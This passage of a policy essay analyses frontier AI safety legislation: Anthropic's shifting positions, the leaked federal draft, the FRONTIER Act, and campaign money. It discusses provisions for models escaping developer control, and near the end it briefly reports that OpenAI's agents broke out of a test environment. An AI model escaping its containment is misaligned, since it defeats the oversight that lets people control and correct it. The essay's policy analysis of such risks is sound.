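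Amodei also said that SB 53 allowed Anthropic to advance stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. The Massachusetts Senate's vote supports the claim for that state. He did not name the bills in the other four states, so an outsider cannot easily check whether they were stronger or what Anthropic did for them. He also did not give their results or claim that they had passed, and in October 2026 the American Enterprise Institute counted only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier AI laws.

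### The opponents' reasons

Both OpenAI and Anthropic would prefer a federal law. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that frontier safety was ideally a federal matter, but that powerful AI would advance whether or not Washington had acted. The two companies disagree about what states should do in the meantime. OpenAI wants states to adopt matching rules, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* quotes OpenAI's warning to Massachusetts about "fragmented oversight."

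The concern about a patchwork of state laws is legitimate, because fifty definitions of a safety incident would waste the time of people who could be working on safety. The concern is weaker when one state is simply stricter than another, because a company can follow the strictest rule everywhere. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours to satisfy Illinois also meets California's 15-day deadline. No company has to break one state's frontier law to obey another's. Requiring every state to copy Illinois would also prevent any state from improving on its rules.

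The lack of qualified auditors is a stronger objection. At an Illinois hearing, an opponent complained that the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist," according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as "one of the most important issues"* (2026). In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, said the requirement was impossible to meet because no recognized standards or certified auditors existed.

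The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this argument weak in Illinois, because companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and an auditor only needs to check whether a company follows its own framework. More troubling, the center says, some frameworks are too vague to audit. For example, an auditor cannot test whether a company has kept a promise that it "may" consult outside experts.

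The same defense does not work as well for Massachusetts. Evaluators there would have to judge the risks themselves, and experts still disagree about how to do that. The evaluation requirement could begin as early as January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the act takes effect to develop a plan with standards for evaluators. The first evaluations could therefore take place before those standards exist. Google objects on these grounds, and its objection is reasonable. A later start date would address it while keeping the evaluations.

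The argument about start-ups is weaker. All these laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, who leads government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, acknowledged that it took account of start-ups' needs, but he feared that regulating how companies develop models would favor the largest ones. Such regulation could hurt a company growing past the threshold, or a start-up that depends on a large developer's models and has to wait longer for them. SB 53 does not delay releases, so it should have little effect on start-ups that depend on those models.

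Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois law imposes a substantial cost or delay on developers, so competition with China is not much of a reason to oppose them. State rules can slow American developers while Chinese ones ignore them, because a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. That would be a stronger argument against a rule that made companies wait for permission to release a model.

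### Whether rivals have moved since 2025

OpenAI has changed its position considerably since 2024, when it opposed SB 1047. In August 2025 it asked California to accept voluntary federal agreements in place of state rules. By May 2026 it was supporting an Illinois bill that requires audits starting in 2028, within a year of California legislators cutting an audit requirement from SB 53 that would have started in 2030. In August 2026 it recommended the Illinois bill to Massachusetts.

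OpenAI has usually shifted its position after a law passed. It accepted California's law once it had passed, then treated it as part of a national standard, and it is now using Illinois's law to argue against going further. This behavior would fit a company trying to stop regulation at the mildest level still available, or one that sincerely valued uniform rules. OpenAI's support for the liability bill makes the first explanation somewhat more likely.

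This shift matters whatever its motive, because each law seems to raise the minimum that companies will accept. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that industry lobbyists urged Illinois to help create a "de facto" national standard. After arguing for matching state rules, they could hardly object to Illinois regulating at all, and the audit became the main point of dispute.

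The other companies show less sign of movement. Google opposed the Massachusetts proposal directly, and its trade groups fought SB 315. Meta praised SB 53 but did not endorse the Illinois bill, which two of its trade groups opposed. xAI's position has become harder to classify since Musk endorsed SB 1047, and Microsoft has mostly stayed out of debates over state frontier bills. The weak version of the claim, that developers back only rules that demand little of them, describes these companies well, and OpenAI so far. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal is the first entry in the table that seriously challenges that claim.

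A third of the table is blank, but a company with a blank entry may still have a position on the bill. A company that dislikes a popular bill can let a trade group fight it and avoid the bad publicity. A trade group may also speak for its most worried members, which can make the others look more hostile than they are. Outsiders can't tell which is happening unless the company states its own position. Legislators could find out by asking each large developer at a public hearing whether it agrees with its trade group.

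## Anthropic's positions on rules stricter than SB 53

No state law on frontier AI yet gives a government blocking power, the legal authority to stop a company from releasing a model or to make it withdraw one. SB 1047 came close in 2024, and Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a blocking power, first in a public framework and then in a draft federal bill that it showed privately to a few congressional offices. The public framework was much stricter than the private draft.

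### SB 1047 and Anthropic's two letters

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Developers also had to undergo yearly outside audits and report any safety incident within 72 hours. The bill's most demanding provision, which has no equivalent in SB 53, barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm," such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

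As written in July 2024, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue a developer for poor precautions before any harm occurred, and it would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers. Anthropic wrote to the legislature that month that it would support the bill only if it was amended. It wanted the bill to rely on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement." A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* found that passage particularly concerning. Under Anthropic's proposal, companies would write their own safety protocols, and if a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. The state could step in earlier only if a company had no protocol, ignored it or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic also asked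 legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division, narrow the whistleblower protections and drop a rule that made cloud providers check who was buying very large amounts of computing power.

Anthropic's reason was that the catastrophes were still hypothetical and developers were still working out how to prevent them, so the state might lock in the wrong precautions. That worry was reasonable in 2024, but deterrence works badly for the largest disasters because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $20 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $200 million (1% of $20 billion). The threat of a lawsuit gives it at most a fiftieth of the incentive it should have.

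Wiener accepted many of the changes in August. He removed the Frontier Model Division and most of the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before harm occurred, although the state could still ask a court to order a developer to stop something dangerous. He kept the audits, the shutdown requirement and the rule for cloud providers. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain and still found parts of it concerning or ambiguous. Anthropic did not endorse the bill, but it was more supportive than OpenAI, Google or Meta.

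In the December 2026 reply to a critic that 凤凰网科技 translated, Amodei says he wrote several alternative designs for the bill and most of the July letter himself, and later phoned Newsom to repeat Anthropic's position. He thinks the original bill had no chance of passing into law, because the governor would almost certainly veto anything that every large AI company opposed. He didn't count Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, as large. He also thinks that by pushing too strong a bill, safety advocates helped create the coalition that fought AI regulation in 2025 and 2026.

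Newsom's veto fits Amodei's premise, since the other companies still opposed the amended bill. It also means the concessions failed to achieve their purpose. Politics can't have been Anthropic's only reason for seeking a weaker bill, because Anthropic argued in its July letter that early enforcement was a bad idea in itself.

### The June 2026 framework

By June 2026 Anthropic no longer thought it was too early for such rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were vague, because disclosure would produce the evidence needed to write precise laws later. He thought there was now enough evidence, above all from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that frontier AI could threaten banks, critical infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He proposed regulating frontier models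 the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft.

Anthropic published a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, alongside the essay. Its main elements were:

- A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block a model or deter its release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk, with safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.
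- The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government had authorized and inspected.
- Developers would have to protect their models from theft, test their own security regularly and report safety incidents promptly.

Of these, SB 53 requires only the incident reports. The framework would also be costly to developers by both of the measures set out earlier, since it goes well beyond what companies already do and could keep a finished model off the market. A frontier model earns nothing while a regulator blocks its release, so a delay of even a few weeks could cost a large developer far more than a $1 million fine.

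Amodei says that nobody pressed Anthropic to propose this and that it was the first large AI company to support testing and audits backed by a power to block releases. The company did have reasons to publish something that month. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Congress was negotiating a deal to override state AI laws in exchange for rules on online safety. A company that expects a federal law has an incentive to offer its own version early, which fits the theory that companies propose rules to forestall stricter ones. But a company seeking the mildest possible law would be unlikely to volunteer a blocking power.

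The framework did not define an unacceptable risk or say who would have to prove what before the government could block a model. A bill has to do both, and Anthropic's first attempt at one became public in October.

### How the leaked federal draft would work

Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section, three possible titles, and penalties left blank or given as figures in brackets. The draft did not mention Anthropic, but a company spokesperson confirmed that it was Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

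The draft federal bill covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and used the same $500 million revenue test for large developers. The lower computing threshold made coverage meaningfully stricter. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below SB 53's threshold, but the federal bill would have covered any of them above 10^25 operations.

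The blocking procedure had several steps:

1. An outside evaluator registers with the Commerce Department.
2. The evaluator examines the developer and its frontier models every 180 days. The developer may pay for this as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
3. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill, it must tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
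4. The department may then petition a federal court in Washington to block the model, and must make its own case for doing so.
5. The court decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.
6. If the department wins, the court can suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

The court could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This list omitted automated AI research, the fourth risk in the June framework, but the draft dealt with it elsewhere.

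Anthropic took the figures from SB 53, which uses them to define which risks a company must write about. The draft used them to decide when a government could act, and it also required the risk to be imminent. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of helping somebody kill 10,000 people at some point in the next two years. The expected number of deaths is 500, ten times the draft's threshold, but a judge could still find that nothing was imminent because an attack was unlikely and nobody knew of a plot. Most of the risks that worry AI safety researchers look like this until shortly before the harm happens.

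### Who checks the evaluators

The draft set no standards for evaluators and required no license, so evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, predicted evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Hashim (2026) quotes Bullock in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* and counts the missing standards among the draft's main faults.

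The rule on payment would have stopped a developer from paying extra for a good result, but not from hiring a different evaluator next time. If an evaluator charged, for illustration, $5 million per assessment, it would earn about $10 million a year from one developer, and could lose all of it by being the strictest firm on the market. The Massachusetts proposal that Anthropic supports has a similar rule on payment, but it also directs the attorney general to plan standards for evaluators.

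Self-certification also differed from what Anthropic had proposed in June. Amodei's essay described private evaluators that the government would authorize and inspect, and that would test models "according to certain standards." The draft also did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or say what counts as a safe model. Hashim objects that this would have left only Congress able to strengthen the rules, while Anthropic itself expects AI to change very quickly. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it asked for regulators to be able to update the rules, so the company had retreated from its earlier position on this point.

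### The court and the states

Judges reviewing a government agency's technical decision usually ask only whether it was reasonable given the agency's evidence. Under the draft, the judge would have given the Commerce Department's experts no more weight than the developer's, even though the developer would know far more about its own model. The judge would also have had to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft contained no instruction to consider the harm that could come from leaving the model in use. A judge might do so anyway, but listing only the harms of blocking the model would encourage a developer that lost to appeal.

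The draft would have overridden state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, but not state laws on matters such as child safety, privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. That would have displaced the main duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would also have stopped Massachusetts from requiring the evaluations that Anthropic was publicly supporting there. The draft's own evaluations would have partly replaced those, but every 180 days instead of every 120, and with no standards for the evaluators.

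The draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It also barred other federal agencies and officials from doing so, according to Stanciuc. Calvin, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry," concluded that it probably made a dangerous model harder to block than existing law does. This is plausible, since a state can now pass its own blocking law and the draft would have taken that option away. But governments had hardly used the powers the draft would have removed, and no state has passed a blocking law. Existing law also has no procedure designed for stopping a dangerous model, while the draft would have created a weak power to do so.

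### A comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Hashim's main comparison is with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in July 2026. Licensed private verifiers would judge whether each "very large" developer's framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk, according to Policy Gradients, a Foundation for American Innovation newsletter that supports the bill. A separate auditor would certify that each large developer was following its own framework, which is roughly what Illinois requires. Fathom, which welcomed the bill, stresses that the government could revoke a verifier's license for poor work.

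The act would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's summary. Violating such an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison, according to PRIA's *HR9925*.

| Issue | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Anyone who registers and certifies that they qualify | Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department |
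| Consequence of poor work | No license to lose | The government can revoke the license |
| Power to set standards for evaluators | None | The department sets the licensing criteria |
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, if the department proves its case | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| When they can act | Imminent risk from one of three sources, above a set level of harm | Imminent catastrophic risk |
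| State rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overridden | Overridden |
| State power to suspend a model on catastrophic-risk grounds | Removed | No equivalent clause |
| Company security, escaped models and automated AI research | Stronger provisions | Weaker provisions |

The important differences between the two bills, shown in the middle of the table, are that under the FRONTIER Act an official can stop a model before having to defend the decision, and a verifier that is too lenient can lose its license. Both bills require the danger to be imminent and override much the same state laws, so these features cannot explain why critics preferred the FRONTIER Act.

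The last row favors Anthropic. Hashim disliked the draft but credits it with good rules on how companies protect their systems and with ways to handle containment failures and the risks of automated research. These provisions matter, given that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment that summer. They would also impose work on Anthropic that the FRONTIER Act would not. A company trying only to minimize its obligations would have left them out.

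The draft required a lot of developers in their own operations and very little of them when they disagreed with the government, so it does not look uniformly weak. Hashim thinks this reflects Anthropic's experience of an administration that had already acted against it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

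### Cimino's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on X within days of the criticism. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic eventually wants in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the reply and responds to it point by point.

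Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He wrote that Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety law only narrowly and in exchange for a very strong federal standard. The company would rewrite the clause to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate developers' ability to shut down their models. But he argued that some members of Congress would not vote for any bill that left the states entirely free. He may be right about the votes, but the draft gave up state authority in return for a federal standard weaker than the one already before Congress.

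He said the harm thresholds came from California law and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz answered that the thresholds had always been too high, and that campaigners had accepted them in California as a compromise when they had less political support.

He defended the role of the court. Anthropic wanted procedures like those that already exist for urgent workplace and chemical dangers, because the power to halt a model is substantial and a government could abuse it. He accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also wrote that the draft left the government's national security powers and export controls intact. That is hard to reconcile with reports that the draft barred every other agency from suspending a model, unless it made an exception for those powers.

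Mowshowitz replied that the workplace comparison works against Anthropic. Under American workplace safety law, the Secretary of Labor also has to ask a court to stop an imminent danger, but can get a temporary order before the employer hears about the case. He added that workplace dangers are ordinary, so it makes sense to weigh costs against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first, with a quick court challenge afterward.

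### The November proposals

Amodei went much further in public six weeks later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that frontier AI legislation rest on five measures:

1. *Risk assessments.* Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, including, according to his December reply, the risks inside the company.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Both would become mandatory.
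3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outside evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.
4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* Developers would have to wait for a set period before using a new model to help build the next one.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* The government could delay or block a release when a model posed a serious safety risk.

The third and fourth would restrict a developer more than anything in the June framework. An embedded evaluator could see problems long before a company chose to write about them. That would partly answer Mowshowitz's complaint that, under the draft, an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Amodei (2026) had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies should improve their models more slowly. Anthropic committed to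 embedded evaluators at that time and has since begun working with some.

The waiting period would slow the research that the leading companies most want to speed up. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. A developer that produced four new frontier models a year would spend 56 days a year unable to use its newest model for this research, though it could keep using the previous one. This would slow the research only a little if models improved slowly, but a lot in the situation the rule is meant for, when each model makes the next one much easier to build.

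A waiting period could still benefit Anthropic commercially. Competitors that are behind would have to wait too, so a company in the lead might find it easier to stay ahead. But a lead is worth less if everybody moves more slowly, and a law would also bind Anthropic in the years when it was behind.

Amodei also changed his position on state law. In December he wrote that federal rules should serve mainly as a floor, letting states be stricter, which is nearly the opposite of the October draft. That position became easier to take after the November elections, when Democrats won both houses of Congress for 2027, as Parekh notes. Cimino's argument that a bill had to limit the states to win votes may be less persuasive in the new Congress.

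The proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic," according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). If they are unlikely to become law, Anthropic risks little for now by backing them. The voluntary measures are better evidence because the company bears the burden of them whether or not Congress acts, but it can also abandon them at any time.

### Amodei's December reply on the draft

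Amodei discussed the leaked draft in the same December post in which he defended Anthropic's record on SB 53. He was replying to a critic who had argued that Anthropic's conduct was inconsistent with its stated support for regulation. 凤凰网科技 does not name the critic, but Amodei began by thanking the person and their colleagues for working toward strong guardrails on AI, so the criticism came from the safety side.

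He said that Anthropic should not have packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill and that the text was too broad on preemption, and he took responsibility for both mistakes. He had not read it himself. He described it as a quick attempt to put the June framework into legal language, not even a first draft of what AI safety legislation in 2027 should look like. If Anthropic had been seriously trying to pass it, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, as he had spent weeks on SB 1047.

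This explanation is believable. The blanks and missing sections fit a text written in a hurry, and a chief executive trying to slip a weak law through Congress would probably have wanted to check it first. But the explanation doesn't match what Anthropic told reporters in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a spokesperson described the contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Congressional offices would have read the draft as a statement of what Anthropic wanted.

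Amodei also claimed that Anthropic advocates the same things in private as in its public frameworks. The draft is the best available test of this claim, because it is one of the few private lobbying documents from the company that outsiders have seen. The claim fails on at least one important point, since the June essay called for evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects, while the draft let evaluators certify themselves. Cimino also said that Anthropic would revise the preemption language to better match the framework's intentions, which concedes a second difference. Both differences made the bill easier on developers, as did the omission of automated research from the grounds for blocking a model. Carelessness could explain the two differences, but careless errors should sometimes have made the bill harder on developers.

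### Whether court review makes regulators stricter

Amodei anticipated that people would attribute such choices to commercial interest, and he used court review as an example of why they might be wrong. He argued that an agency with unlimited power over releases never has to develop a disciplined process and so may approve things too easily, while an agency that must justify its decisions to a court tends to become more rigorous. A law that sounds lenient may therefore be strict in practice.

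The argument has some merit. An agency that expects to face a judge has to hire competent staff, keep records and write down its reasons. An official with unlimited discretion can approve a model because the company is a political ally. A powerful regulator can also be too lenient. The FAA can keep any airliner out of service, but it let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max. After two crashes had killed 346 people, regulators in many other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

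But the draft's court would not have fixed that kind of failure, because it would have heard only cases in which the Commerce Department wanted to block a model. If the department wrongly left a dangerous model alone, it would not have had to justify that decision to a judge. Review of this kind makes an agency more careful only when it blocks something. To make the department careful about allowing models too, a law would have to let somebody challenge its failure to act, or require the developer to show that its model was safe before releasing it.

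American chemical regulation, one of the areas Cimino cited, shows how court review can weaken a regulator. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos after about ten years of work. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. The agency then made almost no use of its power to ban existing chemicals until Congress rewrote the law in 2016. Having to satisfy a court encouraged thorough work but also made the power nearly useless. The FDA ran into the same problem with its graphic cigarette warnings.

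The effect depends heavily on who has to prove what. Suppose the available evidence suggests a 30% chance that a model is dangerous enough to meet the legal standard. The model can stay on the market if the government must show that it is more likely than not dangerous, or if the developer must show only that it is probably safe, since there is a 70% chance that it is. But if the developer must show this with 95% confidence, as a regulator might reasonably demand for a possible catastrophe, it must keep the model off the market until it has better evidence. Aircraft makers face this last kind of burden, because no airline can carry passengers on a new design until the FAA has certified it. Aviation, Amodei's own model for AI regulation, therefore puts the burden on the manufacturer, while Anthropic's draft put it on the government.

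It also matters whether review comes before or after an order takes effect. Federal mine inspectors can order miners out of a dangerous area on the spot, and the mine's operator can contest the order afterward. The FAA can ground aircraft with an emergency order that takes effect immediately. Officials in both systems still have to defend their reasons, so they have the incentive for rigor that Amodei describes, but people are not exposed to the danger during the challenge. Delay would matter even more for AI models that anyone can download, because a court order can't recall copies people already have.

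Amodei makes a good argument for having courts review blocking decisions, but it does not justify reviewing them in advance or ignoring the agency's expertise, the features of the draft that critics attacked. An emergency order with a court hearing a few days later would protect Anthropic against an unfair government nearly as well, though the company would lose a few days on the market when the government is wrong.

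### Whether Anthropic's support weakens as obligations grow

Anthropic has continued to support rules as they have become stricter, which suggests that it does not back only those that demand little of it. It endorsed SB 53, then supported annual audits in Illinois and more demanding evaluations in Massachusetts, and by November 2026 was asking for a legal limit on how fast it could use its own models in research. AI had become more dangerous in the meantime, and the political climate had changed, so Anthropic may have been responding to these changes. But a reluctant company would not have proposed a blocking power before other large developers did.

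Anthropic's support weakens specifically when an official would decide whether it may release a model. In 2024 it asked California to drop the proposed regulator and to act before a disaster mainly when the danger was imminent. The 2026 draft created a regulator that could not set standards and could stop a model only by proving imminent danger to a judge. The two positions are very similar, even though Amodei's public view of the risks had changed considerably between them.

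This pattern is consistent with both principle and self-interest. Someone who believes in strict safety rules can still distrust a particular government with discretionary power over a company, especially if that government has used such power erratically. A company that wants to look strict while keeping control of its releases would behave the same way. A bill that gave an official this power with good safeguards, such as prompt court review, published reasons and equal treatment of all developers, would help distinguish the two explanations. A principled company should accept the bill, while a self-interested one would be expected to find another objection.

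The FRONTIER Act could become that kind of bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but it is very unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when it would lapse. If its sponsors reintroduce it, Anthropic will have to take a position on licensed verifiers and emergency orders, which its own draft lacked. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will support or try to amend bills according to how well they match his November principles. An amendment to speed up court review of an emergency order would fit those principles, while one requiring the court's permission first would return to the October draft's approach.

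The bill's preemption clause will be a second test. The version introduced in July would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, which conflicts with Amodei's new view that federal law should mainly be a floor. If Anthropic asked Congress to remove the clause, it would be giving up a single set of national rules, which has commercial value to the company.

Massachusetts legislators must decide sooner, by 5 January, but their proposal contains no blocking power, so it can test only Anthropic's support for outside evaluation. California may offer a harder test later in 2027, if legislators write a bill based on the recommendations Newsom ordered on independent verification and kill switches. When Anthropic asked the state to weaken SB 1047, it argued in part that the dangers were still hypothetical, an argument it has since given up.

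## Lobbying and campaign money on both sides

Anthropic has spent far more on the campaign for AI rules than SB 53 is likely to cost it in a year. It gave Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The $40 million total is eight times $5 million, a generous estimate of what complying with the law might cost each year. The gifts are also direct evidence about the second half of the weak version of the claim, that other people must pay for the push for stricter rules.

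### What Anthropic gave and on what terms

In February, Anthropic (2026) described the gift as support for public education about AI and listed the priorities it shared with the group: transparency rules for frontier developers, a strong federal framework that would not override state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side. It mentioned no limit on how the group could use the money.

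Reporters understandably treated the gift as campaign money. On the day of the announcement, Public First Action launched advertisements supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, according to The Spokesman-Review. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described the group's Democratic committee as backed by Anthropic.

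The restriction became public in April, when Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with campaign finance law. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections (Transformer, *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*). When Anthropic announced the second gift in July, it wrote that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office (Anthropic, 2026).

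This restriction is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to stay out of campaigns, because federal contractors may not make political contributions in federal elections. A developer that sells to the government therefore has a legal reason to keep its money out of those elections.

Anthropic didn't correct the mistake for two months, which probably helped Public First Action. As Transformer points out, a group that seemed to have a rich company behind it could reassure politicians and attract other donors without spending any of that company's money on elections. After the restriction became public, Transformer said the group might be a "paper tiger."

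The gifts were small for Anthropic. $40 million is about 0.004% of the company's value, which Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts at close to $1 trillion. If annual revenue were $50 billion, an illustrative figure, $40 million would be 0.08% of it, or about seven hours of sales. A company acting out of self-interest could easily spend that much to please recruits and customers, or to oppose a campaign that a competitor's president was funding, so the gifts are not a very costly signal of sincerity.

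Some of the shared priorities would also help Anthropic commercially. Export controls make it harder for Chinese competitors to buy advanced chips. In July Anthropic also asked for action against distillation attacks, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. There may be good security reasons for both policies, but a donor that gains from part of a group's program has a reason to fund the group even if it cares little about the rest.

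### How the non-profit and its super PACs fit together

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of US non-profit that can campaign on policy without naming its donors. It works with three super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First works with both parties. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the non-profit in November 2025.

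A 501(c)(4) may spend money on elections as long as this is not its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. It can also run "issue ads" about a politician that don't count as election spending, though according to NOTUS these must avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat." Public First Action ran one saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and urging voters to call him about AI safeguards. Such an ad is legally about policy, but it probably helps Gottheimer with voters. Whether Anthropic's money could pay for it depends on how the gift agreement defines influencing an election.

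The non-profit has also paid for most of the super PACs' work. The table combines figures through the end of September 2026 from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) with the Public First super PAC's own filing, which runs through the end of June.

| Super PAC | Received from Public First Action | Share of what it raised |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $15.4 million | 74% |
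| Defending Our Values | $7.9 million | 94% |
| Public First | $1 million | 20% |

Those transfers total about $24 million. If the group has respected Anthropic's restriction, all of that money came from other donors, whose names are not public. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* drew the same conclusion in April, when the transfers totaled $5.5 million, and found it ironic that a group campaigning for transparency was hiding its donors. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page on the writer Molly White's election tracker, says that Anthropic is the main funder of the super PAC network. The company's restriction makes that very unlikely, though its staff did give directly.

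### Whether the restriction changes anything

Money is interchangeable, so a restricted gift can still increase election spending. Suppose a non-profit has $30 million and spends half of it on elections, about as much as the usual reading of the tax rules allows. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The non-profit can use the gift for its education work and move its own money to elections. Its total is now $50 million, so it can spend up to $25 million on elections, $10 million more than before, without using any of the gift. An unrestricted gift would have raised the limit by the same amount.

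Public First Action did not need this extra room for election spending. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Only $20 million of that came from Anthropic. If the group spent everything it raised, the other $60 million alone would have allowed about $30 million of election spending, which is more than it sent to the super PACs. It may also have bought some election ads directly.

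Anthropic's gifts therefore increased election spending only if they covered education and lobbying that the group would otherwise have paid for with other money. That seems plausible for at least part of the $40 million, since a policy group would have wanted to run a policy campaign even without Anthropic's money. But outsiders can't tell how much, because the group doesn't have to publish how it used each donor's money.

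### What Anthropic's leaders and staff gave

The restriction does not apply to Anthropic's employees, several of whom gave large sums for elections. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $1 million from Amodei on 4 May and $2,154,900 from five other employees in June. Together they gave 93% of what that super PAC raised in the quarter. *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's automated comparison of 13 outlets, shows that press reports have put the employees' total anywhere from $1.26 million to $2.2 million, but the filing resolves the discrepancy.

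During the same quarter, the Public First super PAC gave $3.3 million to other committees. Over the election cycle, it gave $4.05 million to Jobs and Democracy, which spent about four fifths of its election money on Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Amodei and his colleagues therefore probably helped pay for outside support for Bores, even though Anthropic could not.

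By early June, Anthropic staff had also made 56 contributions totaling $186,000 to Bores's own campaign, compared with $73,800 from Google's much larger workforce and $57,500 from OpenAI's staff, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. An Anthropic employee gave $290,000 of the roughly $400,000 that Dream NYC, a separate super PAC supporting Bores, had raised by the end of March.

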